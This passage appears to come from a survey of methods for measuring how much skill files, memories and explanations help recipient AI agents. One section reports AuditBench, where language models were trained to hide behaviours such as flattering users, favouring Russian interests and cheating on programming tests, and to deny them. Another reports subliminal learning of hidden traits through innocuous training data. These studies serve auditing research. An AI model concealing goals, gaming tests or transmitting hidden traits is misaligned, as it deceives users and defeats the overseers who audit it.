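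The models passed 68.3% of the tasks with no file, 67.5% with the relevant file and 66.9% with the office guide. The pass rate was 0.6 points higher with the relevant file than with the office guide (95% interval −2.2 to +3.4), so the relevant file's length is unlikely to have cancelled out a large benefit from its content. But irrelevant instructions may also do some harm, and Huang does not treat the office guide as a harmless placebo.

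The experiment also lacked a *positive control*, an artefact that should work if anything does. If an expert's skill file had raised the scores on these tasks, the failure of the generated files would be stronger evidence that those files were poor. Without such a control, we can't rule out that no text of this kind could have helped.

### Sham artefacts

A sham artefact is a closer match to the real one than irrelevant text is, because it keeps the same subject, form and apparent source. It is the better comparison when the recipient might respond to the appearance of expert help. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), two language models made correct judgements 47.9% of the time with a real explanation, 45.8% with a placebo explanation and 45.0% with none. The differences were not significant, but with only 60 cases the experiment could easily have missed an effect of several points.

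Designing a sham means deciding what replaces the useful content. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, replaced it with something false. They were studying leakage: when an agent comes across the answer during a test, does its score depend on having found it? The agents answered questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage, under three conditions:

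- **CLEAN.** The agent searches only the passages that the benchmark provides.
- **GOLD.** One passage contains an added sentence that states the correct answer.
- **SHAM.** The same passage contains the same sentence with a wrong answer of similar type and length.

The model, question, search method and scoring rule stay the same. Luo and Peng gave each model 135 questions through four interfaces to the same passages, for 540 runs per condition. The first three columns of figures are success rates, and the last two are differences in percentage points.

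| Recipient | CLEAN | GOLD | SHAM | GOLD − CLEAN | GOLD − SHAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% | +18.0 | +25.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% | +16.9 | +23.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% | +11.3 | +19.1 |

All six differences have 95% intervals that exclude zero. GOLD minus CLEAN is the usual measure of uplift, but it might reflect a general effect of the added sentence, such as drawing attention to a useful passage. SHAM also includes the sentence, so GOLD minus SHAM removes that effect and tests whether the score depends on the answer being correct.

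GOLD minus SHAM is not a measure of benefit, though, because SHAM is not a condition without information. It contains misinformation, which lowered every model's score by 7 to 8 points relative to CLEAN. The two contrasts are related as follows:

GOLD − SHAM = (GOLD − CLEAN) + (CLEAN − SHAM)

For Llama, the 25.9-point contrast consists of an 18.0-point gain from the correct answer and an 8.0-point loss from the wrong one, allowing for rounding.

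The danger is clearer in a second version of the experiment, where Luo and Peng split the planted answer across two passages, one linking the question to a code word and the other defining it. On these 36 questions, Qwen2.5 32B scored 79.9% in CLEAN, 84.0% in GOLD and 69.4% in SHAM. GOLD beat SHAM by 14.6 points (interval 5.6 to 25.0) but beat CLEAN by only 4.2 (interval −4.9 to 13.2). An evaluator who ran only GOLD and SHAM might report a 15-point benefit, when most of the difference came from the wrong answer lowering the SHAM score.

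Splitting the answers also made a simple leakage detector fail. The detector scored each run by whether a single passage contained the words of both the question and the agent's answer. When one sentence stated the answer, it separated runs that had relied on the planted answer from honest successes with an accuracy of 0.93 to 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the split answers, accuracy fell to 0.38 for Llama and 0.14 for Qwen, so the detector tended to rank the honest runs as more suspicious. The paired comparison still detected the dependence on the planted answer in both models.

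In a third version, the planted sentence gave the answer in another form, such as "Peachtree St." for "Peachtree Street", but the scorer still used the original form as its reference. Qwen's success rate was 10.5 points lower in GOLD than in CLEAN. Luo and Peng attribute this to how they constructed and scored the answers, rather than to a general harm from correct information. An artefact can lose points in the same way if it leads a recipient to phrase its answers differently.

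The experiment used a single benchmark, questions with mostly short answers, and three fairly small models. It also tested planted facts, which are easier to falsify than advice. For the spreadsheet checklist, a neutral sham might list sensible steps for a different kind of fault, and a false sham might list steps that damage the file. The neutral sham gives a better estimate of benefit, while the false sham tests whether the agent follows the checklist. An evaluator who uses the false sham should also include the condition without an artefact.

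### The best existing artefact

When users already have an artefact, they need to know whether a new one is better. Zhang warns that the better of two artefacts may still leave the agent worse off than having none. This comparison therefore also needs a condition with no artefact. *SkillOS* (2026) trains a model to curate skill files for a frozen recipient. It compares the result with no memory, with existing memory methods and with the same curator before training. The first comparison measures the value of having the system, the second measures its advantage over the alternatives, and the third measures the effect of training the curator.

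If the new artefact contains better advice and is also better organised, the comparison can't separate the two effects. In *SkillJuror*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of organisation by holding the content fixed. They merged each task's skill files into a single document, then split that document into a short opening file and linked supporting files that the agent could open as needed, an arrangement called *progressive disclosure*. Making the second version from the first, rather than both from the original, left less opportunity for the content to change. They used automated checks and a model-run audit to look for lost commands, thresholds and requirements. The audit flagged 3 of 968 items, which the experimenters reviewed and accepted.

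GPT-5.4 attempted 82 SkillsBench tasks five times in each condition, using the Codex harness. It passed 29.0% of its attempts with no skill file, 42.0% with the single document and 46.1% with progressive disclosure. With progressive disclosure, the agent opened an average of 3.85 different skill resources per run, compared with 1.18 with the single document, partly because there were more to open. It also returned to them more often in the later stages of a task.

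The evidence for a higher pass rate is much weaker. The 4.1-point gain has a margin of ±6.0 points, so the true effect could be from about −2 to +10. Progressive disclosure did better on 23 tasks and worse on 15, with 44 ties. If the arrangement made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about a quarter of the time. The skill content clearly mattered for this agent, but the way it was organised may not have.

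Even with such checks, content is held fixed only approximately. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026) rewrote skill files at different levels of detail, restricting each version to an agreed list of content. It still names meaning, length, emphasis, order, terminology and formatting as ways the versions might differ.

### The same extra compute

An artefact can improve performance just by getting the agent to do more work. If the owner could buy that work directly, the relevant comparison is an agent without the artefact but with the same budget.

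*Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti et al., 2026) made this comparison for agents that operate websites. It tested three methods that turn an agent's earlier attempts into workflows, executable skills or written lessons for later tasks. Writing and retrieving this material uses tokens on every task. The control was a plain agent allowed 15 steps per task instead of 10, with duplicated text removed from the web pages it read.

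On 655 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, the plain agent had the highest average success rate with all three models. With Gemini 3 Flash, it solved 44.8% of tasks using about 74,000 tokens per task, while the three methods solved 39.3% to 41.0% using 83,000 to 107,000. With GPT-5.4-mini, it solved 32.7% and the three methods solved 24.6% to 29.0%, though at least one of them used fewer tokens. On a set of workplace tasks, the plain agent tied with the best of the three methods.

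The budgets matched only approximately. Token use varies with the actions an agent takes, so Hajimiri and colleagues limited the number of steps rather than tokens, and on a few tasks the plain agent used slightly more tokens than the agents it was compared with. The control also changed two things at once, adding steps and removing duplicated text. In a separate test that Zhang describes, the extra steps mainly raised the success rate, and removing the duplicated text mainly saved tokens.

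Some artefacts help more than the extra compute alone. The memory method in *Memory as Belief* (2026) makes three attempts at each question and has a judge model select one, so its advantage could have come from the additional attempts. Three rival memory methods still scored lower on both benchmarks used for this check when they had three attempts and the same judge.

A comparison under a fixed budget measures efficiency. Zhang stresses that it does not invalidate the simpler comparison with no artefact, because an owner with money to spare may care only about the total gain. The evaluator should set the spending limit before the runs begin and apply it to both conditions. Matching runs by what the agents happened to spend is less reliable, because the artefact affects spending.

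### How many tasks and how many runs

Whatever the comparison, the measured uplift will differ from the true one by chance. Write n for the number of tasks and s for the standard deviation of the per-task differences in success rate. The 95% interval extends in each direction by about

1.96 × s / √n

With 87 tasks, as in SkillsBench, and a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error is 0.4/√87, or 4.3 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval is ±8.4 points. To narrow it to ±5 points, the evaluator needs (1.96 × 0.4 / 0.05)², or about 246 tasks.

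An experiment with 87 tasks will often miss a real effect. If the true uplift is exactly 8.4 points, the estimate will fall below 8.4 about half the time, and the confidence interval will then include zero. The true uplift has to be about 12 points for an 80% chance of a significant result. In SkillJuror, the margin of ±6.0 points on 82 tasks implies a standard deviation of about 28 points. With that standard deviation, Chen and colleagues would have needed about 176 tasks for a gain of 4.1 points to just reach significance.

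Repeated runs reduce only part of the error. Write b for the variance of the true uplift between tasks, w for the run-to-run variance of the two conditions added together, and k for the number of runs per task in each condition. Then

s² = b + w/k

With b = 0.06 and w = 0.30, three runs per condition give the standard deviation of 0.4 used above. Other plans with the same values come out as follows:

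| Tasks | Runs per task in each condition | Total runs | s | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87 | 1 | 174 | 0.6 | ±12.6 points |
| 87 | 3 | 522 | 0.4 | ±8.4 points |
| 87 | 10 | 1,740 | 0.3 | ±6.3 points |
| 261 | 1 | 522 | 0.6 | ±7.3 points |

For the same 522 runs, tripling the number of tasks gives a narrower interval than repeating each task three times. Even with unlimited repeats, the interval for 87 tasks would be no narrower than ±5.1 points, because the uplift would still depend on which tasks the evaluator chose. Repeats make more sense when tasks are expensive to write or when the evaluator wants to know about particular tasks.

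The value of repeats also depends on how much the recipient varies. In Huang's main experiment, which used single replies and settings that limit randomness, all three repeats agreed in 93.4% of cases, so the second and third added little. Agents that take many steps can be less predictable. Hajimiri and colleagues ran their plain agent with GPT-5.4-mini three times on 106 WebArena tasks, and its success rate had a standard deviation of 4.8 points across the runs. The evaluator can use a small pilot to roughly estimate b and w before committing to a plan.

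Repeated runs of the same task are not independent. Luo and Peng had 540 runs per condition but only 135 questions, so they calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole questions, keeping each question's runs together. Treating the 540 runs as independent could have shrunk the intervals to as little as half their proper width.

### Choosing the best of several drafts

If an evaluator tests many drafts from a producer and keeps the one with the best score, that score is too high on average, because the winning draft is likely to have been lucky as well as good.

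Suppose that 20 drafts do not help the other model at all, and that the evaluator measures each one's uplift with an independent standard error of 4.3 points. Each estimate is zero on average, but the largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The top-scoring draft will therefore appear to help by 1.87 × 4.3, or about 8 points, on average. This average is 5 points with 5 drafts and almost 11 with 100. With 20 drafts, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant benefit.

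Comparing all the drafts with the same baseline runs gives their estimated benefits some error in common, which reduces the exaggeration. If half of the error variance comes from the shared baseline, the best of 20 worthless drafts will appear to help by about 5.7 points instead of 8.

Picking the top draft is still sensible when the drafts differ in quality. If their true uplifts vary as much as the measurement errors do, about half of the winner's apparent lead over the average draft is real. The evaluator needs to measure the winner again to find out how large its uplift is. Rerunning the same tasks removes the luck of the earlier runs, but the winner may also suit those tasks unusually well. Using new tasks avoids both problems, as long as the evaluator sets them aside before comparing any drafts and uses them only once.

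Selecting tasks creates the same problem. Zhang describes a study in which Song and Wei kept 38 pairings of task and model where every skill file had raised the pass rate by at least 4 points. Expanding the set of available skill files to 202 then lowered the pass rate by 21 points. In the version Zhang examined, Song and Wei do not state whether they used separate runs to select the pairings and to measure the effect. If they used the same runs for both, part of the fall would have happened without the extra files, because pairings that had scored high by chance would have returned to their usual scores.

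### Ceilings and floors

Tasks that the recipient always solves can't show a benefit, and tasks far beyond its ability seldom show one. In Huang's experiment, 28 of the 56 tasks had pass rates above 80% without a skill file, 11 had pass rates below 30%, and 17 were in between. If a skill file added 5 points on those 17 and nothing elsewhere, the average gain would be 1.5 points, too small for this experiment to detect. The measured effect on the 17 tasks was −2.6 points, with an interval from −11.1 to +5.2, so the true effect could be a modest benefit or a larger loss.

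An evaluator can avoid the extremes by choosing tasks of moderate difficulty, but needs to choose them using separate runs from those that measure the baseline. Otherwise, the selection creates false uplift. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each task, and the evaluator keeps only the tasks it failed on the first run, so the recorded baseline is 0%. When the agent runs again with a useless artefact, it will solve about half of those tasks, and the artefact will appear to add 50 percentage points.

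One of Luo and Peng's checks shows how a sham condition helps avoid giving a correct answer too much credit. Llama failed 80 questions in CLEAN. It then solved 43.8% of them in GOLD, where the planted answer was correct, and 13.8% in SHAM, where it was wrong. Comparing GOLD only with the failed CLEAN runs would have credited the correct answer with all 43.8 points, but the difference between GOLD and SHAM was 30.0 points.

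### When the baseline moves

An uplift figure goes out of date when the recipient changes. If a provider replaced the weak agent's model with the strong agent's, the checklist's 25-point gain would apply to a recipient no longer in use.

Gains that were real with weaker models may shrink as models learn to plan and navigate for themselves. Hajimiri and colleagues suggest that this may already have happened to some memory and skill methods, whose designers assumed that models could not complete the tasks unaided. Luo and Peng's planted answers also helped the weaker model more, raising Qwen2.5 14B's score by 16.9 points and the 32B model's by 11.3. The larger model's 5.0-point lead in CLEAN therefore disappeared in GOLD. But weaker models do not always gain more, because an agent that writes its own artefacts may write worse ones if its model is weak. Hajimiri and colleagues give this explanation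 for the three methods' especially poor results with GPT-5.4-mini.

Updating the model on only one side of the comparison is a worse mistake, because the model's improvement is then attributed to the artefact. Training the recipient creates the same confusion. *TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Ma and colleagues of models trained to crop and zoom into images, which found that most of the improvement came from the model itself rather than from the tool. *TACO* therefore has the model answer just before it uses a tool and again after it has considered the result, so that comparing the two answers cancels out what the model already knew.

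Providers can also change a model or its servers during an experiment. Alternating runs with and without the artefact, rather than finishing one condition first, spreads such changes across both conditions. When a new model arrives, the cheapest first step is to rerun the condition without the artefact. If the new model already solves nearly every task, the artefact can improve the results very little, and the remaining question is whether it now makes them worse.

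## Choosing recipients and testing transfer between models

Testing an artefact on one recipient doesn't show whether it would help others. An evaluator who expects several models to use it, or expects to replace the current model soon, can measure the uplift for each likely recipient. The results fit in a *transfer matrix*, a table of uplift with one row for each producer and one column for each recipient.

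### Building the matrix

Suppose that the strong agent wrote the spreadsheet checklist that raised the weak agent's pass rate by 25 points and lowered the strong agent's own by 2. The weak agent then writes a second checklist for the same repairs. Testing both checklists on both agents gives four uplifts, in percentage points:

| Producer | Weak recipient | Strong recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Weak agent | +8 | +5 |
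| Strong agent | +25 | −2 |

The diagonal cells give each agent's gain from its own checklist (+8 and −2), and the off-diagonal cells give its gain from the other agent's checklist (+25 and +5). An evaluator who tested each checklist only on the agent that wrote it would discard the strong agent's checklist, which produces the largest gain in the table.

Each recipient needs one set of runs with each producer's output and one baseline set. Six producers and six recipients therefore require 42 sets, or 4,200 runs for 100 tasks with one attempt each.

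Comparisons within a column are the most reliable because the cells share the same baseline, which cancels out. Comparisons along a row involve two baselines, and a lucky baseline run lowers every cell in its column. To test whether a producer writes especially well for itself, the evaluator should therefore compare its diagonal cell with the rest of the column. A large diagonal cell on its own may only mean that this recipient gains from almost any artefact.

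As the SkillsBench results showed, the same model in a different harness counts as a different recipient. If the producer refined its artefact by testing it on a particular model, the matrix should also include recipients that were not used to refine it.

### Summarising a row

The natural summary is the mean uplift over the expected users, weighting each column by its share of use. If a fraction w of the repairs go to the weak agent, the strong agent's checklist has a mean uplift of 25w − 2(1 − w), and the weak agent's has 8w + 5(1 − w). The two are equal when w is 7/24, or about 29%.

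| Share of repairs done by the weak agent | Strong agent's checklist | Weak agent's checklist |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | +19.6 | +7.4 |
| 50% | +11.5 | +6.5 |
| 20% | +3.4 | +5.6 |

The ranking reverses in the last row even though no cell of the matrix has changed. An unweighted average over the tested models hides this choice by treating them all as equally common.

The weak agent's checklist has the better worst case, at +5 compared with −2. The worst case is a suitable summary for someone who publishes an artefact without knowing who will use it. The strong agent's checklist harms half the recipients, while the weak agent's harms none. If the owner can tell the recipients apart, giving each the checklist that works better for it yields 15 points on an even mix, more than either checklist alone.

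Noise makes the worst result across recipients look worse than it is. If an artefact helps each of ten recipients by exactly 5 points, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 4.3 points, the lowest estimate will average about −1.6 and about 12% of recipients will appear to be harmed. Zhang's remedy for counting harmed tasks also works for recipients. A recipient counts as harmed only if its whole confidence interval lies below zero.

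### Transfer between models

*SKILLGEN* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) built a matrix of six models for each of four benchmarks. The benchmarks cover household chores and science experiments in text-based worlds, as well as web navigation and social reasoning. GPT-5.4-Mini wrote all the skill files from records of each source model's successes and failures, so each row represents the model whose experience the files drew on, not the model that wrote them.

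Of the 120 off-diagonal comparisons, 70% were zero or positive, and 42% were above +5 points. The method tests each file on tasks set aside for the purpose and rejects those that help too little. Rejected files stayed in the matrix as empty files with an uplift of zero, so they count towards the 70% even though they provided no help.

Each cell is based on 100 tasks. If a useless file changed the result on a quarter of them, equally often in each direction, the standard error would be 5 points and the measured uplift would exceed +5 points about 16% of the time. The observed rate is 42%, so many of the large gains are probably real, although some of the losses could be due to chance.

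Files from Qwen-2.5-7B's runs transferred best on the household tasks, and files from GPT-5.4-Nano's runs transferred best on the science tasks, although other models scored higher on both without help. This may be because weaker models make more mistakes worth writing about.

Bao, Xie and colleagues (2026) offer more direct evidence for this idea in *SkillMentor*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to invent tasks that a frozen recipient does badly on, and to write skill files that correct the failures. They added a file to the recipient's library only if it raised the recipient's score on the task by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. They built libraries for eight recipients, then gave each library to all eight without further training.

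The pattern appears in the uplifts for the four Qwen3.5 recipients on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated phone and computer apps. Uplifts are in percentage points, and B stands for billions of parameters.

| Library built from the failures of | 9B recipient | 4B recipient | 2B recipient | 0.6B recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | +11.0 | +6.9 | +1.2 | +3.5 |
| 4B | +10.3 | +10.7 | +4.1 | +1.3 |
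| 2B | +11.2 | +10.8 | +8.9 | +3.0 |
| 0.6B | +11.3 | +10.4 | +8.3 | +10.7 |

Libraries from smaller models (below the diagonal) helped larger models about as much as the larger models' own libraries did, but libraries from larger models (above the diagonal) helped smaller ones much less. The full matrix shows the same pattern when its eight models are ranked by their scores without skill files. The 28 transfers from weaker to stronger models raised scores by an average of 8.8 points, compared with 8.9 from the recipients' own libraries. The 28 transfers from stronger to weaker models raised scores by an average of 4.2 points, compared with 8.6 from the recipients' own libraries. On BFCLv3, a test of calling software functions correctly, transfers to stronger models matched the recipients' own libraries at 19.0 points, while transfers to weaker models averaged 9.0, compared with 17.4. Every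 transfer on both benchmarks improved the recipient's score.

Bao and colleagues argue that a strong recipient fails less often during training, so the library built from its failures omits procedures that weaker models need. On AppWorld, the library built from the 9B model's failures has 29 skill files, and the one built from the 4B model's has 42. But library size can't be the whole explanation, because across the other six recipients the 29-file library gave an average uplift of 3.8 points on AppWorld, compared with 3.0 for the 42-file library. A sharper test would be to sort the files by the mistake they correct, then check whether each recipient's remaining failures match the gaps in the library it received.

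### Transfer between harnesses

*MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li et al., 2026) kept the model fixed at GPT-5.5 and changed the agent around it. Three agents wrote skill files for a 75-task version of SkillsBench. A fourth agent, Hermes, then attempted each task five times with each set of files.

| Skill files given to Hermes | Score on all 75 tasks | Uplift | Tasks with a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.24% | – | – |
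| Written by Codex | 37.01% | −0.23 | 47 |
| Written by Claude Code | 45.97% | +8.73 | 44 |
| Written by people | 48.02% | +10.78 | 75 |
| Written by MUSE-Autoskill | 51.90% | +14.66 | 47 |

The same underlying model produced files in one harness that did not help Hermes and files in another that raised its score by almost 15 points. A matrix with rows labeled only by model would not show this difference.

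Tasks without a file from the producer scored zero, even if Hermes could have solved them unaided. This made little difference to MUSE-Autoskill's score, though it could have penalised the producers heavily. On the 47 tasks for which MUSE-Autoskill produced files, Hermes scored 59.0% without them and 82.8% with them. These figures and the overall baseline imply that Hermes scored less than 1% on the other 28 tasks unaided.

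Leakage is a bigger concern, because each producer wrote its skill file from a record of its own attempt at the same task. One file, for a car's cruise control, included tuning advice and the exact output format that the verifier requires. With this file, Hermes succeeded in three of five runs, up from one without it. The table may therefore measure how well each agent records a solution, rather than how well it explains a method. Testing Hermes on new tasks of the same kinds would separate these two abilities. Leakage also makes the comparison with human-written files unfair, because SkillsBench's contributors had to write theirs independently of the tasks.

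### Why a retention ratio does not measure uplift

Some studies summarise transfer by how much of the original score survives. *SKILLADAM* (2026) optimises skill files for GPT-5.5, gives them unchanged to GPT-5.4-mini, and reports a *retention ratio*, the target model's score divided by the source model's score. Write b₁ and b₂ for the two models' scores without a skill file, and u₁ and u₂ for their uplifts. Then

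retention = (b₂ + u₂) / (b₁ + u₁)

If the file has no effect on either model, the ratio is b₂/b₁, which can be close to 100% when the models are similarly capable. This is because the ratio compares overall performance, much of which each model would achieve without the file.

In *SKILLADAM*, the method's own skill files have an average retention of 81.3% over six benchmarks, and those from a rival method, SkillOpt, have 76.2%. Applying the same formula to the scores without any skill file gives 78.0%. Retention is therefore higher with no file than with SkillOpt's files, even though those files raised GPT-5.4-mini's average score by 14.2 points.

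A file can also retain most of its score while making the recipient perform worse. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, SkillOpt's file retained 76.1% of its original score, but GPT-5.4-mini scored 66.4% with the file and 73.1% without it, a loss of 6.7 points. The scores without a file came from an earlier study, so a difference in set-up could account for part of that loss.

The ratio can even rank benchmarks in the wrong order. The files from *SKILLADAM* retained 90.2% of the score on SearchQA, a question-answering test, and 77.4% on OfficeQA, which asks about historical US Treasury documents. But the benefit transferred far better on OfficeQA, where the uplift shrank from 39.0 points on GPT-5.5 to 33.7 on GPT-5.4-mini, than on SearchQA, where it shrank from 9.8 to 3.0.

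Reporting the uplift and baseline for both the source and the target is safer than dividing the target's uplift by the source's, because that ratio becomes unstable when the source's uplift is small.

### Do weak or strong recipients gain most?

The choice of measure also accounts for some of the disagreement about which recipients gain most. Bao and colleagues conclude that weaker recipients benefit more, based on the percentage increase over each model's starting score. Two of their AppWorld results, each with a library built from the recipient's own failures, give different answers under different measures:

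| Recipient | Without | With | Gain in points | Increase over starting score | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30.0% | 41.0% | 11.0 | 36.7% | 15.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 20.8% | 30.5% | 9.7 | 46.6% | 12.2% |

The weaker model is ahead only on percentage increase, which favours low starting scores. The 9B model, the strongest of the eight, gained the most points on both benchmarks.

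In Ma and colleagues' main experiment, each model used a file made from its own runs. The three models that started at 35% to 39% gained 3.6 to 4.8 points, and the five that started at 54% to 59% gained 3.3 to 10.1 points. Ma and colleagues suggest that a recipient needs enough ability to carry out a procedure and enough room to improve. However, the source changed along with the recipient, so the weaker models' smaller gains might reflect worse files.

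Giving every recipient the same artefact removes that problem. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called Recuris. For each benchmark, an agent built on Claude Code studied the failures of one model, Doubao-2.0-Pro, and assembled a memory package of skill files, a record of unfinished goals, and checks on whether each goal is complete. Nine other models then received the package unchanged. The benchmarks include τ²-Retail, which tests customer service for a shop, and SkillFlow, which consists of families of tasks that share a procedure. Each model attempted every task four times.

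| Recipient | τ²-Retail, without | Gain | SkillFlow, without | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.1-3B | 9.7% | +13.4 | 0.3% | −0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 68.0% | +0.3 | 6.0% | +1.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.6% | +10.2 | 7.8% | +2.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 77.6% | +2.0 | 15.1% | +3.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 78.2% | +0.3 | 35.3% | +13.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 62.8% | +8.3 | 42.2% | +16.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.5% | +4.8 | – | – |
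| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.3% | +17.8 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 72.4% | +15.6 | – | – |
| Doubao-2.0-Pro (source) | 58.1% | +23.3 | 34.6% | +16.8 |

On τ²-Retail, the nine recipients gained 8.1 points on average, about a third of the source model's gain. None scored lower with the package, and five of the nine gains have confidence intervals that exclude zero. These figures may be somewhat high for all ten models, because the 114 test tasks include 28 that Yu and colleagues used to build or screen memories.

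On SkillFlow, the stronger recipients gained much more. Models that started below 16% gained at most 3.4 points, and those that started above 34% gained at least 13.5. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to the package containing procedures, which help only a model that can carry them out. The results fit this explanation, but weaker models would also gain little from almost any artefact if the tasks were far beyond their ability.

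τ²-Retail has no such pattern. Room for improvement can't explain the results, because Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash started about a point apart and gained 15.6 and 4.8. Yu and colleagues argue that the retail package mainly supplies discipline about finishing what the customer asked for, so its value depends on how often a model leaves work undone. Tests on Doubao support the first half of this claim. Adding only the skill files raised its score by 2.0 points, with an interval that includes zero, while adding only the record of goals and its checks raised it by 23.9. The second half needs a count of how often each recipient leaves a required change unmade without the package, to see whether the models with more omissions gain more.

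Starting scores on τ²-Retail are also a poor guide to a model's strength. Each model plays the customer as well as the agent, so different models face different customers. This may partly explain why Qwen3.5-9B starts 19 points above GPT-5.6 Sol.

Most of these results make sense if an artefact helps recipients that make the mistake it addresses and can carry out the remedy. Weak models often can't carry out the remedy, and strong models often don't make the mistake. Ranking models by strength will therefore predict uplift poorly, and evaluators should choose recipients that fail in different ways as well as recipients with different scores.

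### When the recipient does not use good evidence

A recipient can also have the right information available and get nothing from it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and then trained them not to admit it. An investigating agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if another model judged any of the guesses right. The experimenters ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool and compared the results with ordinary chat alone.

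Here the artefact is each tool's output, and the baseline is chat alone, which had a success rate of 35.5%. Several tools that revealed relevant signs in separate tests did not improve on that rate. Asking the model to continue raw text, outside the chat format, left it about the same. Reading summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program, lowered it to 30.9%, and comparing normal answers with answers produced after altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest lowered it to 22.3%.

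Sheshadri and colleagues give three explanations, one of which is that the agent underused the tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text continuation, the agent never tried it. Success with this tool rose to 58.0% when a helper model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results at once. Underuse was therefore probably a large part of the problem, but the helper also added model calls. Giving a baseline agent the same extra compute would show how much of the gain came from those calls.

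Another explanation is that the summaries distract the agents. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of them used their questions to test ideas from the summaries. They found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone, but found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60. An average over behaviours would show a small loss and hide both the large gain and the large loss.

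Finally, the agent sometimes saw the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given test cases. A tool that reads the model's internal activity showed features related to competitive programming, but the agent then asked generic coding questions. With another model, the summaries described enthusiasm that grew during a conversation, and the agent mistook it for flattery.

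These explanations call for different remedies. A harness can insert unused information into the prompt, and a filter can remove misleading leads. If the recipient can't interpret the evidence, it may need a clearer explanation or may need to be replaced with a better model. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the gap may narrow as agents improve, but their experiment has only one investigating model, so it covers a single column of a transfer matrix. Running the same tools with a stronger investigator would test whether the gap narrows.

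### When transfer depends on a shared base model

In all these experiments the recipient reads the artefact while working. When the artefact is training data, it can change the recipient in ways that no one reading the data would notice. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues prompted a teacher model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence that broke the required format, then trained a student model on the rest. Although the data contained only numbers, the student named the owl as its favourite animal far more often after training.

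The effect generally appeared only when teacher and student had the same base model, meaning they started from the same weights. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 influenced each other, but they appear to share a starting point. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if the student starts from the same weights as the teacher did, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs can't move it away from the teacher's behaviour, whatever the outputs are about.

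Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, reproduced the effect and traced most of it to a small number of tokens where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. They also found that paraphrasing the prompts was usually enough to suppress it.

Hidden signals of this kind transfer only between models that share a base model, but other training data can work across base models. For half of the AuditBench models, Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama on conversations in which Claude openly displayed the target behaviour, and Llama acquired it despite having a different base model. An evaluator who tests training data only on copies of the model that produced it can't tell which kind of transfer caused a gain. If the gain disappears with a student from another model family, it may have depended on shared weights rather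 than on the content of the text.

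## Scoring explanations and summaries by what they let another model predict

Most recipients so far had practical tasks, such as repairing a file or using a website. Others use an explanation to predict another model's answers. A good explanation should make that model easier to predict, a property researchers call *simulatability*. Similarly, a good summary should make the original text easier to predict.

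### The teacher–student test

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, designed a test for explanations that highlight words. The *teacher* is the model under study, in this case a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The *student* is the recipient, a separate model that learns to imitate the teacher. The producer is the method that chooses which words to highlight. The test has five steps:

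1. Run the teacher on a set of reviews and record its labels. The true labels play no part, because the student has to imitate the teacher's mistakes too.
2. Highlight the 10% of words in each review that the explanation method rates as most important to the teacher's decision. Fixing the share stops a method from scoring well just by highlighting more.
3. Train one student on the reviews and the teacher's labels.
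4. Train another copy of the student on the same reviews and labels, with the highlights added.
5. Give both students new reviews without highlights, and count how often each one agrees with the teacher.

The explanation's score is the agreement rate of the student trained with highlights minus that of the student trained without them. It measures uplift when the explanation is used as training data.

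Pruthi and colleagues tried two ways of training on highlights. *Attention regularisation* penalises the student for putting attention, the weight it gives to each word, on words that aren't highlighted. *Multitask learning* trains the student to predict both the label and which words are highlighted.

A student trained on 1,000 reviews without highlights agreed with the teacher 91.5% of the time. Highlights based on the teacher's own attention raised agreement to 93.9% under attention regularisation. With highlights from LIME, a method that fits a simple model around each input, agreement was 91.3%.

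### Why the students take the test without explanations

Suppose a method highlights the opening words of every review that the teacher calls positive, and the words just after them in every review that it calls negative. A student that saw the highlights during the test would agree with the teacher every time without learning anything about reviews. Withholding the highlights during the test prevents this. When Pruthi and colleagues tried this highlighting method on the same student, agreement fell from 91.5% to 82.8%, probably because the student had learned to attend to the wrong words.

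An explanation could also get an undeserved high score by including all of the teacher's weights, which would turn the student into a copy. Pruthi and colleagues prevented this by allowing only highlights and by including students with a different architecture from the teacher's.

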